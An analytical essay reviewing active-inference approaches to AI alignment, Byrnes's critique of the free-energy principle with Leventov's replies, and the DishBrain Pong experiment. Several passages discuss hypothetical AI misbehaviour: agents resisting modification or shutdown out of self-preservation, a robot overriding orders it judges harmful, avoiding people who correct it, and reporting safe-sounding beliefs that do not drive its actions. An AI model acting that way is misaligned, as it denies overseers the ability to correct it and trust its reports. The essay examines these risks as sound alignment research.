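Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) set out the most ambitious plan in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*. All 20 authors list the AI company VERSES as an affiliation, so the paper is partly a company's plan for its own technology, though most also hold university posts. Millidge, a co-author, has since become a sceptic.

They propose a network of people, software agents and sensors that pass beliefs to one another. Each agent has a generative model with explicit states, and its messages contain probabilities, so the recipient also learns how confident the sender is. Their analogy is six people in a dark room with an elephant. One person would need some time to identify it by touch, but six people who tell each other what they feel will soon agree. This works only because they all know what a trunk is, so the agents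 likewise need a shared model and a common language.

Sharing beliefs can also make a group overconfident. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an elephant is present, and each report of a trunk is three times as likely if it is. One report raises the probability to 75%, and two independent reports raise it to 90%. But if the second person is only repeating the first, the probability should stay at 75%. The proposal calls for every message to state its origin, which would help, and notes that agents that prefer certain partners can form echo chambers.

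An agent's preferences in this design are prior beliefs about what normally happens to "the kind of thing I am". Some are precise, such as not being eaten, and others are loose, such as having coffee rather than tea in the morning. The proposal doesn't explain in any detail who would choose these preferences for an artificial agent.

They call current AI systems "black boxes". Active inference would be safer, they argue, mainly because auditors could query an explicit generative model and trace how it reached a conclusion. They also argue that agents with shared models could take one another's perspective. They admit that none of this would remove bias from the data or prevent abuses of power, and they expect society to need regulation and new norms too.

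The paper contains no experiments but includes a timetable. It allows six months for agents that seek information as well as preferred outcomes, one year for agents that plan around what they will come to know (which it equates with artificial general intelligence), two years for agents that understand their users, and eight years for a planet-wide superintelligence. The first three periods have passed, even counting from the revised version of January 2024. The AI systems that most people use are still deep networks that optimise a fixed objective, which the paper places at stage zero.

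### Learning what people value

Under other proposals, an agent would get its values from the people around it. *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022), by Safron and colleagues, challenges the common view in alignment that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. They argue that intelligence and values are entangled in an active-inference agent, because the world model that lets the agent plan also lets it understand other minds and make decisions with them.

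Safron and colleagues are also unusually hopeful about mesa-optimisers, which are learned systems that pursue goals of their own. Most alignment researchers worry about these systems because their goals may differ from those the designers intended. Safron and colleagues think the right training could give such a system a stable personality, with "value cores", or states that it keeps returning to in its plans and actions. The abstract reports no experimental results.

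Stability helps only if the values are good to begin with, because the stability that would protect a value core from corruption would also make a bad one hard to correct. Understanding other people doesn't ensure good values either. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) concede in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that a hostile agent could use a good model of other people to manipulate them.

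They propose an agent that learns a person's world model and then acts to fulfil the preferences in it. This requires structure learning, which means working out what the hidden variables are and what causes what, as well as estimating numbers in a model that someone else has designed. They define harm to a person as

harm = −ln P(d)

where d is the data the person has at that moment and P is her own model of the world. Harm is therefore her surprise, and well-being is its negative. An AI is aligned with her if what it does has high probability under her model. As the authors point out, a rock can meet this standard without being any help, so they add a more active goal and illustrate it with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

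Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In the mathematical version, the robot prefers low harm to high harm and scores each action by

G = KL[q(h | a) || p(h | C)] + ambiguity

where h is the person's harm, q(h | a) is the robot's prediction of it after action a, and p(h | C) is the preference distribution over harm. Suppose the robot wants harm to be low 99% of the time. A person is walking towards an icy path. If the robot stays silent, harm will be low with probability 0.8, and if it warns her, with probability 0.95. The risk terms are 0.43 and 0.04, so if ambiguity is equal, it favours the warning.

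Asimov's other two laws tell a robot to obey orders and to protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with an earlier law. Da Costa and colleagues expect the robot to learn both from the first law, because disobedience usually surprises people and so counts as harm, and a destroyed robot cannot prevent harm. But the robot may ignore an order that it thinks would leave someone worse off. Da Costa and colleagues therefore want to limit what it can do until it understands better than people do what benefits them.

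The robot would also copy the person's planning horizon. If she thinks only a week ahead, it might not protect her from harm that is a year away. The authors expect this to matter less when the robot looks after many people, since the longest horizon among them should then apply. They leave open how to weigh one person's harm against another's.

The definition of harm is the weakest part of the proposal, because Gershman's objection to treating expectations as preferences applies to it directly. Under this definition, relief can count as harm. If someone with a chronic illness expects pain on 95% of days, a day of pain has a harm of about 0.05, and a day without pain has a harm of about 3. A robot could also reduce harm as defined here by teaching people to expect very little.

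Nobody has built this robot. Da Costa and colleagues describe their account as conceptual because it needs agents that can learn the models of agents unlike themselves, and no such agents exist yet.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) represents concern for others as an adjustable number, λ, the weight an agent gives to another agent's expected free energy (G) when it plans. For illustration, suppose the agent minimises its own G plus λ times the other's. An action that raises its own G by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 1 is worth taking if λ is above 0.2. Someone still has to choose λ, and the agent has to be right about the other's preferences.

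### Beliefs written in English

Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, wants to make an agent's beliefs readable by writing them in ordinary language. A standard active-inference agent stores its model as four tables of numbers. One relates observations to hidden states, another describes how actions change those states, and the other two hold the agent's preferences and starting beliefs. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) replaces all four with sentences that a language model writes and revises. For example, a preference might be to find the simplest solution that passes every test.

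The agents form a hierarchy with people at the top. Preferences pass down from level to level, and error reports pass up. Designers would put fixed safety rules in the starting prompts. An error in a low-level agent could not spread without approval from a higher level, and several agents could check an important decision.

Wen also has the language model assess free energy in words. The model considers whether a belief balances accuracy against complexity, then whether the belief is close to the correct one and the evidence is strong, and repeats both assessments until they agree. Wen presents this as a way for the system to check itself. In the thermometer example, the two ways of splitting F had to give the same number because they were the same quantity, but two verbal judgements by one language model can agree and both be wrong. Unless something calculates and minimises F, the mathematics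 doesn't guarantee what the agent will do.

Wen hopes that an agent that minimizes surprise will also respond well to correction. It might, but it could also reduce its surprise by avoiding the people who correct it.

He has not tested the design, but suggests trying it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. He also suggests measuring how the agents respond to human feedback and whether their preferences drift. He acknowledges that reasoning in language may become so complex that it cancels the safety benefits, and that specialised agents may be hard to coordinate as their number grows.

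### Copying people, then changing the results

In the comments on Byrnes's 2023 post, Beck suggested a way to use human behaviour as a safety limit. He was worried about an AI that receives an order to end world hunger and does it by killing everyone. His alternative has four steps:

1. Observe how people make decisions in some area, and record the joint distribution of their actions and outcomes.
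2. Train an agent to reproduce that distribution, so that on average it behaves like the people.
3. Choose a somewhat better distribution of outcomes, and train a second agent to produce it while keeping the distribution of actions the same.
4. Since some outcomes may be out of reach, make small changes and retrain each time.

Suppose doctors see 100 patients, 50 of whom need a drug. They prescribe it to 50 people, but only 35 of those need it. An agent could write the same number of prescriptions, all for the 50 patients who need it. Outcomes would improve a great deal without any unusual action.

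But fixing how often the agent takes each action doesn't control when it takes that action. If a chemical plant's operators open a certain valve once a day, an agent that also opens it once a day could choose the worst moment. The outcome distribution would have to rule that out, so the designers would still need to list the outcomes that matter.

Byrnes liked the aim of making AI follow human norms but doubted that anyone could collect the necessary data on human actions. Most human actions are mental, such as recalling a memory or deciding what to think about, and cameras can't record them. Even visible actions are hard to identify, since an arm may move deliberately or because somebody bumped into it. And an AI that does research has to invent things, so the outcomes people most want from it don't appear in any record of past human actions.

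These objections are strongest against using the method to build general AI, which is what Byrnes had in mind. A scientist's visible actions are mostly typing and walking, and a system that copied how often she does each would not be able to do science. The method looks more plausible for a narrow job with good records, such as prescribing one drug. But a system limited to such jobs would not replace the general systems that worry alignment researchers.

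### Is a preference distribution easier to get right than a reward?

One attraction of a preference distribution is that, by default, it doesn't encourage an agent to pursue a goal without limit. An agent that gets one point of reward per paperclip has a reason to go on making paperclips forever. If it instead has a preference distribution centred on 100 paperclips, making a million would be a failure. Friston and colleagues describe their agents as satisfying many constraints at once, whereas a reinforcement learner maximises a single quantity. A careful designer could also write a reward that peaks at 100, so the preference distribution helps when the designer wouldn't have thought to do that.

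The same feature can cause trouble, because the agent treats the distribution as a target. Suppose designers are willing to tolerate harm 10% of the time, so they give the robot a preferred distribution in which low harm has a probability of 90%. An action certain to result in low harm has a risk of 0.11, while one that causes harm 10% of the time has a risk of zero. If ambiguity is equal, the robot prefers the second action, even though the designers meant 10% as an upper limit.

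Da Costa and colleagues argue that the risk term makes agents cautious, since it steers them away from outcomes with a low preferred probability. How far it does so depends on the numbers. Imagine a robot that delivers medicine and can take a slow route or a fast one:

| Outcome | Preferred probability | Slow route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | about 90% | 50% | 98% |
| Late | 10% | 50% | 1% |
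| Kills a pedestrian | one in a million | 0 | 1% |

The risk is 0.51 for the slow route and 0.15 for the fast one. If ambiguity is the same on both, the robot favours the fast route, on which it kills someone one time in a hundred. The formula uses the logarithm of the preferred probability of a death, so even a value of one in a million adds only a small penalty. To make the slow route score better, the designers would have to set that probability below about 3 × 10⁻²². Setting it to zero would make the risk infinite for every plan with any chance of a death, so the robot could no longer rank most real plans.

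Someone who writes a reward function also has to decide how much worse a death is than a late delivery, but they can directly write down a penalty that is obviously huge. Few people have an intuition for the difference between probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻²².

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) reports experiments comparing four ways of specifying the preferences of agents that move around a grid of nine squares. The goals were either hard or soft, and the designers either added intermediate goals or left them out. Even in this small environment, the choice affected how well the agents reached the goal. The agents had no record of their past actions and had to infer them from what they observed. Leaving out the intermediate goals changed which actions they inferred they had most likely taken. Designers would have far more to specify for an agent working in a hospital or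 a city.

Learning preferences from people would avoid writing them by hand, but Beck's point applies here too: behaviour alone does not separate what people value from what they believe. Da Costa and colleagues suggest assuming that a person minimises expected free energy, then inferring their preferences from their behaviour. The inference is only as accurate as that assumption, and people make many choices that do not fit it.

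### Would the beliefs stay readable?

The proposals disagree about whether active inference models are easier to interpret than neural networks. Friston and colleagues consider their explicit states an advantage. Wen thinks that in complex environments the standard tables of preferences are no easier to read than a network's weights, so he turned to language.

Size is one reason to side with Wen. A model with only 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million possible states. Designers can split the model into small parts that are easy to read one at a time, but an agent's behaviour depends on how the parts interact. In a hand-built model, somebody has also given the variables names, such as "warm", whereas an agent that learns its own structure, as Da Costa and colleagues want, will invent variables that nobody has labelled. An auditor would then have to work out what each one represents, much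 as interpretability researchers already do with neural networks.

A reader of an agent's model also needs to know whether a probability in it is a forecast or a goal. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) bases its theory of alignment on active inference because a single free-energy function covers perception, learning and action. Its formula for G uses one distribution, p(s,o), with no separate term for preferences. An auditor who found that such a model gave a probability of 0.9 to "the user agrees with me" could not tell whether the agent expected agreement or was trying to bring it about. Wen's design is better for this purpose because it keeps beliefs and preferences separate.

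Plain English has a different weakness, which is that the written beliefs may not drive the agent's behaviour. Wen raises this objection to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. He worries that a model could learn to give "safe-sounding" answers that have little to do with what it does. His own agents also run on language models, so they could write a reassuring list of beliefs and act on something else. Researchers could test this by editing a written belief and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match, ideally on tasks where the agent has some reason to hide its aims.

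### When the agent's own priorities win

Leventov warns that active inference could also undermine alignment. An agent's goals in this framework are beliefs, and it can hold some more firmly than others, so it might come to rank its belief that it minimises free energy above the preferences its designers gave it. For example, an assistant trained to believe that it is helpful might later conclude that it is, more fundamentally, a system that keeps its own surprise low. If a user then asked it to do something that would make its future very uncertain, it might give up being helpful.

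The strength of this warning depends on what the agent takes the belief to mean. If the belief is only Friston's near-tautology, every possible action satisfies it, so it can't conflict with an order. The danger arises if the agent treats the principle as an instruction to keep existing in its present form, because it would then have a reason to resist being changed or switched off.

An agent might acquire such a motive without any theory about itself. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, reports that a model of agency based on active inference accounts for self-preservation and resource acquisition, two standard examples of instrumental convergence. Wen expects versions of both to emerge in his system and wants researchers to watch how obsolete agents behave when they face removal. As a safeguard, he would require each agent to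 state such goals in plain language, as extensions of the preferences it received, so that people can object. This safeguard would work only if an agent that was trying to survive disclosed that goal.

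## Steven Byrnes's case against the principle, and the replies

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Byrnes accepts parts of predictive processing. He agrees that the human cortex, together with the thalamus, holds a generative model, predicts sensory input and revises the model when a prediction fails. For example, someone who sees a ball land without bouncing will not expect a bounce next time. Byrnes also agrees that the cortex interprets its input by something loosely like Bayesian inference, and that the model includes a person's own actions, so that someone about to stand up predicts that her head will move. He would not object if a neuroscientist put this hypothesis into mathematics and found variational free energy among the terms, because the hypothesis could still turn out to be false.

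Byrnes objects to the principle as a grand theory of the whole brain, including circuits such as the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. He trained as a physicist and learned about the principle mainly from books by sympathetic writers such as Andy Clark and Anil Seth, along with some papers and blog posts. Sennesh and Millidge also tried to explain it to him. He later revised his critique, adding an objection in December 2024 and clarifying two others in June 2026. Leventov answered the original version point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, and the two argued further in the comments.

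### A tautology one can ignore

Friston and Byrnes agree that no experiment could refute the principle. Byrnes concludes that he never has to think about it. He takes its premises to be roughly that a thing holds together and keeps its internal conditions steady. Anything that follows from the principle also follows from those premises, so he can reason from the premises directly. He admits that one could say the same of any theorem, so he judges this one by whether it saves any work.

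Byrnes contrasts the free-energy principle with Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. The laws are the same in every direction, for instance, so a molecule drifting alone through space keeps its angular momentum. A physicist could prove this without mentioning Noether, but her proof would closely resemble that of the general theorem. Mathematical trivia is just as true, but people come across it only if they look for it. Byrnes considers the free-energy principle to be like the trivia. He has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that wasn't easier to discuss without the principle.

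One commenter replied that the same objections apply to Hamiltonian mechanics, which describes a physical system by its positions, its momenta and a formula for its energy. In the commenter's view, it too is almost an unfalsifiable tautology, it applies to both atoms and stars, it lumps positions together with momenta, and most people find it easier to picture particles moving in ordinary space. The commenter suggested that Byrnes's objections, if sound, would count against a framework that physicists use constantly.

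Byrnes answered that a friend who refused to learn Hamiltonian mechanics would keep running into it when doing quantum mechanics or working out which quantities a system conserves. He said Hamiltonian mechanics makes some things harder to think about and others much easier, whereas in his experience the free-energy principle only makes things harder.

The commenter's parody rebuts part of the original argument by showing that a framework can be tautological and universal and still be valuable. Byrnes's remaining claim, about the principle's usefulness, rests largely on his own experience. One good example of an idea about the brain that is obvious with the principle and obscure without it would be strong evidence against that claim. He asked for one, and the main candidate anyone offered was an experiment on neurons in a dish.

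Millidge had already suggested a way to compare unfalsifiable principles in *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020). He invented a "Principle of Prime Action", under which every particle moves so that its action, a number that physicists compute from its whole path, is prime. No observation could refute this, because some formula for the action will always give a prime. The principle of least action is nonetheless better, because the formulas it needs are generally simple. For a particle moving freely through empty space, the formula involves only its kinetic energy. By this standard, the merit of the free-energy principle depends on whether simple generative models describe real creatures or every creature needs a contrived one.

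Advocates often invoke the prestige of physics more directly. *Forced Friends* (Radomski and Dołęga, 2024) counts at least ten academic publications that compare the free-energy principle with Hamilton's principle, the formal name for least action. Some call the two similar, while others treat Friston's principle as an instance of Hamilton's. Radomski and Dołęga point out that Hamilton's principle covers systems whose total energy stays constant, whereas living things constantly exchange energy with their surroundings. If the two principles are equivalent, then, the free-energy principle doesn't apply to organisms. They conclude that the principles are at most analogous. The success of Hamilton's principle in physics is therefore no evidence for Friston's. This doesn't undermine the commenter's parody, which needed only one example of a useful general framework.

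Byrnes treated the principle as a proven theorem, which may have been generous. Another commenter, who had spent a good deal of time on the primary sources, could not find a statement and proof of the kind that textbooks give for Noether's theorem. Biehl (2020), in *A technical critique of the free energy principle*, examined the version in Friston's paper "Life as we know it". The Bayesian interpretation in that paper depended on a certain function having a minimum for the system to move towards, but the function was constant, so Biehl concluded that the interpretation was unjustified.

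Leventov argues that the theory developed a great deal in 2022, when Friston and others produced a version based on whole paths through time that doesn't need a steady state. He thinks it may be unfair to judge the principle on older work. That is reasonable, but it then matters which version an author means when calling the principle true by definition.

### Bacteria and brains

Byrnes next objects that the principle applies equally to bacteria and people. Neuroscientists want to know how curiosity works, what causes borderline personality disorder, and why neurons in one particular brain region send signals to another. Bacteria have little like any of these, so he finds it odd to expect a principle that also covers bacteria to be a helpful first step toward explaining them in people.

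A reader pointed out that the laws of physics also apply to both. Byrnes admitted that his line was a bit of a cheap shot but defended the idea behind it. He said the laws of physics are an extremely tight constraint because, given the starting conditions, they determine everything that happens. Another commenter added that even a little general physics rules out getting energy from nothing, while knowing that something stays alive and in one piece rules out far less.

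Byrnes argues that the free-energy principle cannot imply that organisms learn a model of the world. He imagines a very simple organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings. It has nothing to learn about its environment, so it never evolves any machinery for learning, yet the principle applies to it as much as to anything else. The claim that an animal learns a model in order to minimise free energy therefore depends on an extra assumption about that animal. Byrnes adds that learning often helps animals survive, which was already common knowledge.

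In the comments, Leventov answered this example by arguing that, in the sense the principle requires, even a rock "learns" about its environment, because its temperature amounts to an inference about the temperature outside. This broad sense of learning keeps the principle universal, but it doesn't help a neuroscientist explain how a child, unlike a rock, can learn to read.

Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who know the mathematics well, made a technical version of the complaint. They argued that the principle, as its proponents usually write it, is uninformative about the way many physical systems change over time. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) is a comment on their critique.

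Natural selection, which another commenter raised, is probably the best counterexample to Byrnes's reasoning. It can also look like a tautology, because whatever copies itself more successfully becomes more common, and it covers both bacteria and humans, yet nobody thinks that makes it a bad starting point for biology. But natural selection passes Byrnes's own test, because biologists who study drug resistance or the peacock's tail can hardly avoid it. Generality is therefore not a defect, but Byrnes has a stronger argument when he says that authors credit the free-energy principle with conclusions that come from their added assumptions. Gershman's analysis of predictive coding, which needed four such assumptions, supports him.

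### A quiz about thermostats

Byrnes also argues that active inference makes simple machines harder to understand. Take a thermostat in which a metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater. An engineer would call this a feedback control system. In the language of active inference, the thermostat and heater "predict" that the room will stay at a constant temperature, and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what would happen in four cases:

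1. The coil is slightly sticky.
2. Two thermostats control one heater, which runs only if both call for heat.
3. The heater runs if either thermostat calls for heat.
4. The heater can switch on only once an hour.

Byrnes bets that people who think in terms of feedback would find these easy, and that people who think in terms of predictions would struggle.

The middle two cases show what he means. Suppose one thermostat is set to 19 degrees and the other to 21. If both have to call for heat, the heater comes on only below 19, so the room settles near 19. If either is enough, the heater comes on below 21, and the room settles near 21. Someone who treats the settings as two predictions might combine them as equally confident bell-shaped beliefs, which gives a peak at 20, the wrong answer in both cases. A careful modeller could avoid the mistake by building the switch into the generative model,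 but she would first have to work out what the switch does.

In an earlier job, Byrnes designed a complicated control system with several interacting loops, some of which reacted to errors while others anticipated them. To design it, he thought about feedback in the ordinary way, and none of the engineers he worked with ever mentioned active inference.

Leventov replied that control theory works well for machines that engineers design but is very incomplete for systems that grow or learn, such as brains and transformers. Byrnes said he had never proposed control theory as a theory of everything. He opposes grand unified theories of the brain, just as he sees no need for a single theory of the body that covers both the shoulder joint and the kidney. He thinks people should describe each part of the brain separately, as a feedback controller if it is one or as performing approximate Bayesian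 inference if it does that.

One commenter mostly agreed with Byrnes but thought he went too far. The commenter argued that some unifying theories of the body are true and valuable, since shoulders and kidneys both consist of cells, contain DNA and result from evolution, but that false ones are much more common.

When Byrnes pressed him on the thermostat, Leventov agreed that describing it as an active-inference agent is unhelpful, conceding Byrnes's point about how to think about thermostats. But he denied that the description is incorrect, because he regards active inference as a mathematical generalisation of simple feedback control. That position creates a problem for his own side, because Byrnes had asked for an example of something that keeps itself intact but is not an active-inference agent, and if a thermostat is such an agent, it is hard to say what wouldn't be.

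Byrnes added that if active inference is an imperfect model, he would expect its advocates to list the organisms, situations and brain regions where it misleads, but he had found that they treat it as infallible. Leventov responded that, besides having a problem with contextuality, active inference probably explains little about memory or about which information reaches consciousness. Byrnes replied that this arguably put Leventov outside the group he was criticising.

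### The lizard

Byrnes makes a similar point about reinforcement learning. He imagines a cold-blooded lizard that moves to warm places when it is cold and to cool places when it is hot, because of a reinforcement-learning algorithm in its brain. One can describe the lizard by its algorithm and reward, or say that it "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make that true. Byrnes thinks the second description adds confusion for no benefit.

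Leventov objected that imposing reinforcement learning on a lizard is no more justified than imposing active inference, and that scientists should find out which predicts its behaviour better. But Byrnes was describing a hypothetical lizard whose algorithm he had stipulated. He explained that if researchers looked inside its brain and found neurons carrying out every step of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, exactly as in a textbook, then someone who described the lizard as running PPO would have discovered how it works. Leventov admitted that he had skipped over the stipulation. In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the example to make the stipulation harder to miss, and he also gave the lizard a definite reward, the negative of the squared difference between its internal temperature and a set point.

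Given the stipulation, the argument is hard to reject, but it covers only systems whose workings we already know. Leventov returned to his general argument for a vocabulary that fits any architecture. The lizard example doesn't rule out such a vocabulary, but the justification for it has to be that it clarifies ideas such as agency, since it will not explain the lizard's movements better than the algorithm does.

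### Two meanings of "prediction"

Byrnes thinks a thermostat "predicting" a steady temperature has almost nothing in common with a supercomputer forecasting tomorrow's temperature, and that Friston's way of thinking conflates the two. He defines an explicit prediction as a signal produced now that the system has optimised to match a different signal that will arrive later. The cortex makes such predictions and uses them to plan. He complains that if the word also covers thermostats, people forget how special this ability is. He even accuses the predictive-processing camp of undervaluing prediction.

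Leventov called this part of the essay bad philosophy. He said Byrnes had not defined his terms, and pointed to a large literature on whether a mind needs internal representations of the world or whether its beliefs can exist just in how it behaves. He also said he barely understood that literature and had no opinion on the question.

Byrnes sharpened the distinction in a June 2026 revision. A system making an explicit prediction updates its model when the outcome differs from the forecast, and it does not "cheat" by changing the outcome. He alludes to a scandal involving a hairdryer on the betting site Polymarket. Someone who bets on a warm day can win by forecasting well or by heating the thermometer. A thermostat is "right" about the temperature only because it changes the temperature.

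This answers Leventov's complaint about definitions, and one can accept it without deciding what a representation is. It also matters for AI. A language model starts out as a forecaster in Byrnes's sense, because training changes the model, not the text. If its output later shapes the text that developers use to train its successors, as Kulveit expects, some of its accuracy could come from changing the outcome. Byrnes's distinction describes this change better than using "prediction" for both forecasting an outcome and changing it.

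In the same part of his reply, Leventov volunteered that he thinks much of the literature glosses over the step from the free-energy principle to active inference. He was not convinced by the sentence in which Friston and colleagues try to justify it, and he prefers to treat active inference as a theory that the principle inspired. If he is right, Byrnes's charge of tautology does not apply to active inference, but active inference also lacks the certainty of a theorem.

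### Perception gets an answer key

Byrnes's most technical objection is that perception and action cannot use the same algorithm. This challenges the central idea of active inference, that the same equations cover both.

When a sensory prediction fails, the world supplies the right answer. Suppose the brain predicts a temperature of 18 degrees and the reading is 21. If the penalty is the squared error, its slope is

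2 × (18 − 21) = −6

The negative sign means a higher prediction would have been better, and the size shows how strongly to correct the prediction. An image with a thousand pixels supplies a thousand such corrections at once. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised learning.

The brain gets no such answer about its actions. If someone chooses one of ten restaurants and has a bad meal, she learns that this restaurant was poor, but not which of the other nine she should have chosen. She has to balance trying the others against returning to a place she already likes, which is a reinforcement-learning problem. Byrnes concludes that one equation may cover both cases, but that a brain needs different machinery for each. He thinks that in the human brain the generative model is centred on the cortex, and the system that estimates future reward is centred on the striatum, a structure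 deep in the brain.

Leventov noticed that Byrnes calls perception and action "at least partly" separate in his heading, but says in the text that they can't be the same algorithm. Leventov accepts that brains and machines almost always implement them separately, but sees no harm in studying them together. A generative adversarial network, for example, consists of two neural networks that train against each other, and nobody could understand it by looking at only one. He also cites Seth's view that perception exists to guide action, so it makes little sense to consider perception alone.

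This shows that a joint description can be useful, but it does not refute Byrnes's argument, since the two networks in Leventov's example also have different jobs. A better reply uses the mathematics of active inference, in which an agent with a good generative model can work out what an untried action would lead to. In the heater example, the agent computed G for both "on" and "off" without trying either. Such an agent still needs feedback to learn the model, but Byrnes says that kind of feedback comes automatically.

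Another reply concerns simple movements. If a person predicts that her arm will be raised and it is ten degrees too low, the error itself shows which way to move it.

Both replies narrow Byrnes's objection. The error in an arm's position is a useful guide to action because raising the arm has an obvious effect on it, whereas the error between being poor and expecting to be rich gives no indication of what to do. Planning with a model helps with such problems, but comparing many imagined futures is still a different computation from correcting a forecast after the fact. Byrnes is right that the single equation hides this difference, but he goes too far if he means that an agent can learn to act only by trial and error.

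### Wanting and expecting

In December 2024, Byrnes added the objection that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. For example, a person may long for a quiet weekend while knowing that the neighbours are having a party. Byrnes thinks this contradicts the foundation of active inference, and he is baffled that he has never seen an advocate address it in a way that made sense to him.

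In his exchange with Beck, Byrnes had argued more fully that an agent that mixes its desires with its beliefs will be prone to wishful thinking. People suffer from this a little, but Byrnes notes that he does not keep opening his wallet expecting to find a huge wad of cash. He attributes this to the brain updating beliefs and desires in different ways. Sensory errors correct the world model, and reward corrects the estimates of what is worth having. He thinks wishful thinking would be much worse if a theory that unites the two were true.

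The charge of contradiction fails for the discrete-time version of active inference. Van Oostrum and colleagues separate the preference distribution from the generative model, and the agent in the cold room turns on the heater because the two differ.

But this answer weakens the appeal of active inference, which was that perceiving and acting are two ways to reduce one prediction error. If the preferences sit in a separate distribution that experience does not correct, they are expectations only in name. The agent then has one distribution for what it expects and another for what it wants, much as a reinforcement learner has a model and a reward.

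Other versions keep the original idea that a person reaching for a cup really does predict that her hand will be on it. She then has to maintain this prediction while she can see and feel that her hand is still in her lap. A defender can say that the brain briefly gives those sensory signals less weight, using the precision weighting that predictive coding already includes. This could explain reaching for a cup, but it is less convincing as an account of a wish that a person holds for years while fully believing that it won't come true.

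### The dark room

The dark-room problem, a closely related puzzle, is older than Byrnes's essay. If living things minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing unpredictable would ever happen?

The standard reply is that surprise depends on the organism's own model of the life it leads. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.001 to a day spent in a dark room without food, and divides the rest equally among a hundred kinds of ordinary day. The day in the dark room has a surprise of −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. Each kind of ordinary day has a probability of just under 0.01 and a surprise of about 4.6. The dark room is therefore more surprising, even though the animal can predict every moment in it perfectly.

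The reply works only if the animal keeps regarding the dark room as unlikely. If it stays there and learns from experience, it might come to assign a probability of 0.95 to another day in the room, and the surprise would fall to about 0.05. The reply therefore needs what Kulveit calls fixed priors, which stop the animal from learning to expect the dark room.

Byrnes also complains that the literature sometimes fails to distinguish what evolution has built in from what an animal learns during its life. Leventov answered that good work on evolution within the framework had only begun to appear in 2022. The standard reply depends entirely on this distinction, because a low probability will protect an animal if evolution fixed it but will fade if the animal merely learned it.

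The dark-room problem therefore doesn't refute the principle. But the explanation for why animals leave dark rooms now depends on the particular priors a theorist assigns to them, and a theorist who can choose any priors could just as easily explain an animal that stays. To test such an explanation, researchers would need independent evidence for the priors.

### Neurons that play Pong

Leventov answered Byrnes's request for a useful claim by citing DishBrain, a system that connects living neurons to a computer game. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reported that neurons in a dish learned to play a simplified version of Pong. Kagan and several others worked for the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, and Friston was a co-author.

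The team grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons. The computer moved the paddle up or down based on the activity in other regions of the culture. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same predictable pulse at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the neurons received unpredictable stimulation of 150 millivolts at 5 Hz for four seconds, and the ball then set off in a random direction.

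Kagan and colleagues based this design on active inference. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, unpredictable feedback after a miss should be enough to teach them, without a separate reward.

The main test covered 399 sessions:

| Group | Sessions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures |
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Chips with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | 6 chips |
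| Cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the game | 42 | 20 cultures |
| Simulations driven by random noise | 38 | 3 random seeds |

The researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the last fifteen, using the average rally length, which they defined as the ratio of hits to misses. Only the mouse and human neurons improved. In the later period both did significantly better than every control group, and the human neurons did slightly better than the mouse neurons. The human neurons had started out worse than the empty chips and the simulations, so some of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. The researchers suggest that this start may reflect poor control or exploration.

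The effect seems to be small. In the comments on Leventov's reply, a reader who went through the results put the average rally at about one hit and thought the later scores were only very slightly better than the early ones. The reader also estimated that the paddle covers almost half of the screen. A paddle that covered exactly half and stayed in a random place would hit the ball half of the time, giving one hit for every miss. Raising that ratio from 1 to 1.2 requires hitting the ball only about 55% of the time. Such a difference could be real without looking anything like skilled play. The number of cultures also matters more than the number of sessions, because repeated sessions with one culture share that culture's peculiarities.

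Leventov then admitted that he had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract and had deferred to its results. He still argued that active inference is the natural explanation, because nobody can simulate such a culture neuron by neuron and theories about brain regions don't apply to a culture that has none. But he conceded that active inference can't be distinguished at this scale from a form of reinforcement learning that needs no external reward. If so, the experiment can't favour either explanation.

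Byrnes thinks the neurons did not learn Pong and that selective analysis made it look as though they had. He linked to a published criticism, but a commenter pointed out that it objected to words such as "sentience" and "intelligence" and did not analyse the experiment, and Byrnes agreed. His claim therefore rests on informal readings of the paper, his own and a few other people's, which give reasons for doubt but don't establish what went wrong.

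Later work on the system has not settled the matter. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning, but it assumes that the cultures can learn. A sceptic would want another laboratory to repeat the original experiment with an analysis fixed in advance.

Even if the learning is real, unpredictability may not be the cause. The signals for a hit and a miss also differ in frequency and duration, and Byrnes adds that they differ in voltage. He guesses that neurons respond to the shape of the electrical signal. Kagan and colleagues ran further experiments that replaced the feedback signals with silence or gave no feedback at all, and concluded that structured feedback matters. Showing that predictability matters would require two signals with the same strength, frequency and duration, one regular and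 one scrambled.

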